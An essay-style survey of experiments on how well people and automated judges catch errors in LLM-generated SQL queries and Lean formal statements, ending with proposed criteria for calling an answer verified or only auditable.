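The results in the left-hand column suggest that displaying the SQL is not enough. People trained in SQL spent a median of about eight minutes on each wrong query and missed the error in 7 of 11 cases. The errors were subtle. One query kept only one of several tied rows, and another used whole-number division, which cut off the decimals of an average.

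Students caught far more wrong queries when the queries were divided into parts, but the samples were small. With 11 judgements in each condition, the exact 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 11% to 69% for whole queries and 59% to nearly 100% for divided ones. Students accepted right queries 6 times out of 6, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate as low as 54%. The test also used only four different wrong queries, two for each of the two questions. Students took longer on wrong queries partly because the procedure had them judge the remaining parts after rejecting one.

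Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, observed 16 people, half with less than a year of SQL experience, repairing difficult queries. They had up to 20 minutes for each query and could use ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, on three of the four tasks. In 43 attempts with ChatGPT, people finished 32 repairs, of which 23 were correct. They accepted a wrong query in the other 9 finished repairs (28%), although they knew from the start that the original contained an error.

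GPT-5.4 alone repaired these queries with 90% to 100% accuracy, so the team did worse than the model and did not meet Fok and Weld's standard of complementary performance. This was partly because participants did not give the model the whole problem. Of 60 prompts about SQL, 33 contained only a query or part of one, and just five also included the task and the table structure. Some participants left out information deliberately because they wanted a hint rather than a solution. Most participants checked the final query by reading it clause by clause or by running it and looking at the output. Only three compared individual output rows with the requirements.

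None of these experiments had a group that saw only the answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) comes closest, but with a language model in place of the user. Claude Opus judged answers about solar cells that another system had derived with SQL. Without help, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers. When it also saw the query and up to 50 rows of results, it accepted 26.0%. The query let it notice, for example, that the system had calculated a mean where the question asked for a median.

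This is the kind of benefit to expect if the argument for showing the logical form is right. Its size is unclear, because part of the change could come from stricter judging in general. The reported figures imply that the unaided model accepted about 84% of the right answers, but there is no matching figure for the model with the query.

Language models cannot reliably replace a human reader in checking long queries. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge 305 whole queries, it accepted 89% of the right ones but caught only 25% of the wrong ones. Dividing the queries into parts raised the share of wrong ones it caught to 40%. A query counted as wrong if its result differed from the benchmark's reference, which may itself contain errors.

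*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) compared ways of presenting a model's solutions to math problems. People detected 73.5% of errors in an ordinary chain of thought, 80.6% in an interactive chain of thought, and 82.5% in an interactive display based on a program. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the interactivity rather than the program.

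### Why the results disagree

The table sets the main experiments beside each other, together with the trials in which Berant and colleagues offered crowd workers seven wrong candidates.

| Experiment | Participants | Queries that were wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berant and colleagues | No technical knowledge needed | All seven, in these trials | Rejected all seven in 77% of trials |
| Rai and colleagues, step-by-step account | No programming background | 43% | Rejected 45% of wrong answers |
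| Zhang and colleagues, whole query | Trained in SQL | 65% | Rejected 36% of wrong queries |
| Zhang and colleagues, divided query | Trained in SQL | 65% | Rejected 91% of wrong queries |
| Ning and colleagues | Novices to experienced users | 100% | Repaired 53% to 60% |
| Sullivan and colleagues, with ChatGPT | Beginners to advanced users | 100% | 72% of finished repairs correct |
| Ipeirotis and Zheng, with GPT-4o | SQL-literate | Not recorded | Answered 46% of questions correctly |

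Several of these figures measure different skills. A person can reject a query after finding one thing wrong with it, but to repair it they must also know what should replace the faulty part, write it correctly and avoid adding a new mistake. Repair scores therefore tend to understate how often people detect errors. They can also overstate it, because people who know that every query is broken will keep looking for errors they would otherwise have missed. SQLucid's high scores come from people who were completing queries, so they do not show how often someone would accept a wrong query that looked finished.

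The difficulty of the errors explains another part of the disagreement. Ning and colleagues suggest that the same tools did better in earlier tests because those tests used simpler mistakes. A wrong column name is visible in a single step of an explanation, but every step may look reasonable when a query loses a tie or truncates an average. Difficulty also explains how people trained in SQL could catch a smaller share of errors than people with no programming background, because the students in the 2026 experiment faced long queries over a company database, while many of the undergraduates' questions were easy.

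The studies also differed in feedback. Rai and colleagues told participants the truth after every question, so participants could learn that the parser was often wrong and become more suspicious. A real user may not discover a mistake for months, if ever. The catch rates in that study could therefore be higher than in ordinary use, although accuracy fell during the session in two of the three groups, so the feedback did not obviously help. Ipeirotis and Zheng's catch rates could instead be too low, because they paid everyone $100 regardless of accuracy, and people who stand to lose money from a wrong figure might check more carefully.

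Perhaps the most important difference from real use is that all these researchers assigned the questions. Participants had to work out what someone else meant before they could judge the query, so some of their errors may come from misreading the question. People who ask their own questions know what they meant and may know roughly what answer to expect. A manager who employs 40 people will notice a headcount of 400. But the same manager may accept a wrong sales figure because it is close to the forecast, so using people's own questions could raise or lower the catch rate.

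## What to do when the logical form is too long to check

To verify an answer, a user has to check the whole logical form against the question, but even a short question can produce a form too long to check. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-to-SQL system for the financial databases of the company Kensho. A query for Nvidia's revenue from 2020 to 2025 needs six joins. A query for Alibaba's revenue in 2024 needs ten, because Alibaba reports in yuan and the query has to convert the figure to dollars. The reference queries average 5.6 joins, and the longest have 13. In *EntSQL* (2026), a benchmark of company questions, 96% of the examples need knowledge that neither the question nor the table structure supplies.

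### Twenty decisions in one query

One of Kensho's questions asks for the "10 largest M&A deals in the financial sector in 2022", where M&A means mergers and acquisitions. The query builds a table of exchange rates in a nested part with three joins, then uses four more joins to find, convert and rank the deals. A reader has to confirm at least these decisions:

| | Decision | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
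| 1 | Both exchange rates come from the same day | `ExchangeRate.priceDate = ER2.priceDate` |
| 2 | The division of one rate by the other is the right way round | `ER2.priceClose / ExchangeRate.priceClose` |
| 3 | The closing rate is the right one to use | `priceClose` |
| 4 | The first rate is the latest version on record | `ExchangeRate.latestSnapFlag = 1` |
| 5 | So is the second | `ER2.latestSnapFlag = 1` |
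| 6 | Only the target currency has to be a major one | `C2.majorCurrencyFlag = 1` |
| 7 | Code 2 stands for M&A | `transactionIdTypeId = 2` |
| 8 | These codes cover the financial sector | `IN (46,48,49,50,51)` |
| 9 | The sector is that of the company being bought | `tr.companyId = Company.companyId` |
| 10 | The date of the announcement counts, not the completion | `announcedYear` |
| 11 | The year is 2022 | `= 2022` |
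| 12 | Cancelled deals count | No condition |
| 13 | Deals without a recorded value can be left out | `transactionSize > 0` |
| 14 | So can deals on days without an exchange rate | `JOIN CurrencyConversion` |
| 15 | The recorded size is the right measure of a deal | `transactionSize` |
| 16 | The size is in the currency named in the same row | `tr.currencyId = exrate.currencyId` |
| 17 | The conversion uses the rate on the day of the announcement | `= exrate.priceDate` |
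| 18 | The ranking is in dollars | `isoCodeTarget = 'USD'` |
| 19 | The largest deals come first | `ORDER BY … DESC` |
| 20 | Ten rows are enough, even if there is a tie for tenth place | `LIMIT 10` |

Another reader might count differently, and the list leaves out the routine links between ID columns. Someone who knows SQL but not the database can check only a few of these decisions, such as the year and the sort order. Nothing in the query shows whether code 47 belongs with the other five. Decision 12 is especially easy to miss because the query contains no text about it. The database records whether a transaction was cancelled, so a cancelled deal could appear in the top ten.

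### How small chances of a miss add up

Suppose a reader judges each decision correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent. The chance that at least one of n judgements is wrong is

1 − pⁿ

If a reader judges 20 decisions independently, each with a 98% chance of being right, the chance of misjudging at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require the reader to judge about 99.7% of decisions correctly.

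Independence is a strong assumption. Someone who misunderstands the exchange-rate table may get several decisions wrong together. If the chance of getting each decision right is still 98%, this clustering makes it more likely that other readings of the query contain no errors. The chance of at least one error could be as low as 2%, if all the errors coincide, or as high as 40%, if no two ever do.

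A failed check does harm only if the query is wrong at that point, so this figure is not the chance of accepting a wrong query. To estimate that, let e be the chance that the model gets a decision wrong and m the chance that the reader misses the error. If the reader never rejects a correct decision, the share of approved queries that are wrong is

1 − ((1 − e) / (1 − e + em))ⁿ

The last column of the table uses e = 2% and m = 30%. The value for m is generous to readers, given how many errors people missed in the experiments above.

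| Decisions | At least one of the reader's checks fails (98% each) | Approved queries that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 3% |
| 20 | 33% | 11% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 46% |

Real readers probably do worse on long queries than these figures suggest, because the miss rate is likely to rise with length. Ning and colleagues found that people handled self-contained errors, such as a wrong value or sorting direction, better than errors in joins, which depend on other parts of the query. Zhang and colleagues, who tested divided queries, cite evidence that people judge even their own queries less well as they get longer.

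### Building the form from approved parts

Many of the twenty decisions recur. Every question that compares deals in different currencies needs the same conversion, so someone can check it once and name it, and later queries can use the name. A company's collection of such definitions is called a *semantic layer*. It might specify that "revenue" excludes refunds. For a question about annual revenue, the model chooses "revenue" and a grouping by year, and ordinary software writes the SQL.

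With suitable definitions, the M&A query could shrink to a plan with six entries: deal value in dollars, type M&A, target in the financial sector, announced in 2022, any status, and the ten largest. If each check is 98% reliable, the chance that at least one fails drops from 33% to 11%. If every plan has to list a status, the reader can also see whether cancelled deals are included.

*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) compared the two approaches on 11 insurance questions, running each 20 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.2% of the time with a semantic layer and 90.0% when it wrote SQL directly. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the figures were 100% and 84.1%. Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, and they had extended the layer's definitions to cover these 11 questions. Before that, the layer could not answer three of them and returned an error message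 instead. A language model wrote the extra definitions, and users have no more reason to trust an unreviewed definition than any other generated query.

An approved part can also prevent errors that are hard to see in SQL. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes a system for insurance data in which the model chooses only from listed concepts and links. One question asks for the total premiums and total losses of each policy sold by a certain agent. Suppose a policy has two premiums, of $100 and $200, and three losses, of $10, $20 and $30. A query that joins the premiums to the losses before adding them up produces six rows, one for each pair of premium and loss, and gives totals of $900 and $120 instead of $300 and $60. Ai's software adds up each amount separately before joining the results. It also distinguishes the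 person who holds a policy from the agent who sold it, although the database stores both in one table.

Ai ran 38 questions three times each. The system was right every time on 37 of them, compared with 21 for a model that wrote SQL from the table structure. The system refused to answer once and never returned a wrong result, while the SQL-writing model returned one in 29 of 114 runs. But Ai developed the system while looking at the benchmark, and the competing model did not have the definitions. Ai also notes that the system does not prove business correctness, because the model can choose a permitted meaning that the user did not intend. For example, it can validly reach an amount of money through either a policy's coverage or its location.

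In *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026), the model still writes SQL, and software checks whether it uses the approved formulas, joins, filters and access rules. If the query breaks a rule, the model can revise it up to three times. The four models Pillai tested never violated the required filters or access rules, partly because the test used the same checks as the system. With the definitions in the prompt but no access policy or enforcement, models violated access rules on 35% to 47% of questions. Enforcement did not ensure that a model would refuse a request for an undefined measure. Finding the approved revenue formula in a query also doesn't confirm that the user wanted revenue.

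So a user who checks the six-entry plan still relies on the people who wrote the definitions and on the software that turns the plan into SQL. The definitions and software are easier to trust than a fresh query because many people use them, and a correction fixes every later answer. But they take work to produce. Sehanobish and colleagues estimate that experts need about a week to prepare the descriptions, rules and examples for a moderately complex database, and two or three weeks for a complex one.

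### Splitting the form into steps

If no approved parts exist, the system can divide the query and let the user check each part against its own question. The M&A query divides naturally into three:

1. How many dollars was each currency worth on each day?
2. Which M&A deals in the financial sector did companies announce in 2022?
3. Which ten of these were worth the most in dollars?

Splitting the query does not reduce the number of decisions, so any benefit has to come from making each one easier to judge. For example, a user can compare a few exchange rates from step 1 with a published source and would immediately see if the division was the wrong way round.

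The students in the experiment described earlier caught far more wrong queries when the queries were divided, and an older test also suggests that dividing queries helps. In *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023), four experienced software engineers judged whether 22 difficult queries matched their questions. They were right 67% of the time when the queries were written as a series of steps in a language called QPL, and 34% of the time when they were written in SQL. The SQL score is oddly low, since half the queries were correct and guessing would have scored about 50%. With only four participants, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

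The user also has to check that the smaller questions add up to the original one. All three steps above could be correct translations, but none of them refers to cancelled deals. If the user wanted only completed deals, the fault is in question 2, not in the SQL that answers it. Errors can also arise between steps, such as when one step calculates yuan per dollar and the next needs dollars per yuan. Zhang and colleagues address this by showing what each input to a step contains and which conditions it already meets.

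These checks take time. Of the 16 people whom Sullivan and colleagues observed, five ran parts of a query to look at intermediate results, and two others said they would have built small test databases if they had had time. A system can save some of this effort by storing checked steps. For example, once an analyst has approved the exchange-rate step, everyone else can reuse it as a named part.

### Pointing the user to doubtful clauses

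Software can also search a long query for signs of error and tell the user where to look. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combines 14 warning signals. Nine come from the query and the database. For instance, SQLens runs each condition alone and raises a warning if no rows meet it. It also compares the joins with the links declared in the database, and flags results that are empty or have a column of only zeros or missing values. The other five come from a language model, which looks for problems such as conflicts with the notes supplied with the question.

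In one example, the question is how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The generated query searches for `jesenik` instead of `Jesenik` and for `Female` instead of `F`, so it returns 0. Correcting both values gives 23, which looks believable but is still wrong because the query also matches client numbers with account numbers, as if they identified the same thing. The correct join gives 26. SQLens can flag the faulty join because the database declares no link between the two.

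Any of the signals can be wrong. SQLens estimates how reliable each one is from its pattern of agreement with the others, without needing queries that people have marked as right or wrong. It uses these estimates to label queries as probably right or wrong, then trains a classifier on the labels. The user gets a report that names the suspicious clause and explains the problem.

Gong and colleagues tested SQLens on BIRD with queries from four systems, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column shows how many errors the same model found when they simply asked it whether each query was right.

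| System that wrote the queries | Wrong queries that SQLens flagged | Flagged queries that were wrong | Wrong queries found by asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 49% | 58% | 10% |
| DIN-SQL | 76% | 82% | 43% |
| MAC-SQL | 45% | 63% | 8% |
| CHESS | 45% | 53% | 16% |

SQLens clearly outperforms the model's self-assessment, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a query is right. CHESS gets about 68% of the questions right, and at the rates in the table, that rises only to about 76% for queries without a warning.

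The most dependable signal in SQLens is an abnormal result, such as an empty one. Between 98% and 100% of the queries this signal flagged were wrong, although it found only 7% to 37% of all wrong queries. The user can confirm the warning by looking at the result. SQLens can also have the language model repair a query, but for CHESS this fixed 40 queries and broke 12 that had been correct, so the user has to check the repaired version too.

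*TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 67 features to estimate the chance that a query is right. Ten come from conventional software and describe the query's structure, such as whether it contains `LIMIT`. The other 57 depend on assessments by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, such as whether the question is ambiguous and whether the database description supports a join. To combine the features, Shukla and colleagues trained a classifier made of seven small decision trees on 2,000 queries, half of them right. TraceSQL accepts a query if the estimated chance is at least 50%, and keeps the evidence behind each feature for inspection.

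TraceSQL correctly judged 62.5% of 1,521 queries from databases it had not seen in training. The results for the individual databases imply that it accepted 65% of the right queries and rejected 59% of the wrong ones. About 57% of the queries were right, so accepting everything would have scored only five points less. TraceSQL accepted 60% of BIRD's human-written reference queries, though some of those are wrong.

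The recorded evidence doesn't always help to locate an error. For a question asking for the top three drivers and their points in the 2017 Chinese Grand Prix, TraceSQL gave a wrong query a 57% chance of being right. The record includes the language model's perfect score for how well the query matched the question, but nothing that identifies what was wrong with the query.

Both detectors reintroduce a learned judge. A user who reads only the flagged clauses, or accepts a query because nothing was flagged, relies on the detector's record with similar queries. That record may not hold for a new database or a stronger proposing model. The detector may also make the same mistakes as the proposing model, especially if both use the same language model, as in the SQLens experiment. A user can avoid this reliance by reading the flagged clauses first and then the rest, but that leaves as much to read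 as before.

### Reading the statement and leaving the proof to a machine

In machine-checked mathematics, the part that people have to read can stay short however long the proof is. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a small program that checks every step of a proof. If the program accepts a million-line proof, a reader who trusts the program only has to confirm that the formal statement, including the definitions it uses, expresses the intended theorem.

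The statement plays the role of the logical form, and it can go wrong in the same way. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A formal version has to say that the set is not empty, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could be attained. If a model leaves this out, the statement is false and can't be proved, which at least gives someone a chance to notice. Changing "there is a point x such that, for every point y" to "for every y there is an x" is worse, because the statement then says only that each value f(y) is no greater than some value f(x). This is true of any function, since x can be y, so Lean would accept a trivial proof.

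Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues measured how often such errors occur in *Beyond Compilation* (2026). They gave 227 statements from university textbooks to a GPT-5.2 agent that could search Lean's library and test its output. Lean accepted 198 of the resulting formal statements as well formed. Two language models flagged 67 of these as missing the intended meaning. Three mathematical reviewers then examined all 67, and a majority confirmed 54 as errors, so at least 27% of the well-formed statements differed in meaning from the original.

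In one statement, the agent had to say that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Its version looks right, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that misunderstandings of how Lean represents things account for 35% of the errors in its collection of formal statements. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0.

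Error messages helped the agent write well-formed Lean statements more than they helped it preserve the meaning. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed statements, of which the two judging models accepted 45 and rejected 9. With Lean's error messages, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127 and rejected 76.

Newer models seem to do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote well-formed versions of 94% and 96% of the statements. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of these versions in total, but two other AI systems, one of them Claude Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed the rejections and classified only four as real translation errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted versions, so the true error rate is unknown. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may also have seen the textbooks in training.

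This arrangement only partly carries over to database queries. A theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, whereas every condition in a query can change what the query means. The closest equivalent is a short plan that fixed software turns into long SQL, as with approved parts. The user reads the plan and its definitions, so the length of the SQL no longer matters. Mathematicians benefit from approved parts too, because thousands of statements share the same library definitions.

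### When to claim only that an answer can be audited

An answer is *auditable* if someone with enough time and expertise could trace it back to the question and the data. This requires the system to keep the question, the logical form, the definitions, the version of the data and the raw output. Verification is a stronger claim, because it means that a particular user has done the checking. A system should say that the user has verified an answer only if all of these hold:

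- The user has confirmed every decision in the form, including conditions it leaves out, except for those inside parts that a named person has approved.
- Nobody has accepted a decision merely because a language model or detector raised no objection.
- The number of decisions left to the user is within a limit that the builder has tested on similar users, with some deliberately wrong queries.

The builder can set this limit by choosing what share of approved queries may be wrong. With the illustrative rates used earlier, where the model gets 2% of decisions wrong and the reader misses 30% of the errors, that share stays below 5% for queries with up to eight decisions. Under this limit, a user could verify the six-entry plan for the M&A question, provided someone had approved its definitions. The original query has twenty decisions, so the system should label its answer as auditable and list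 who, if anyone, has audited it.
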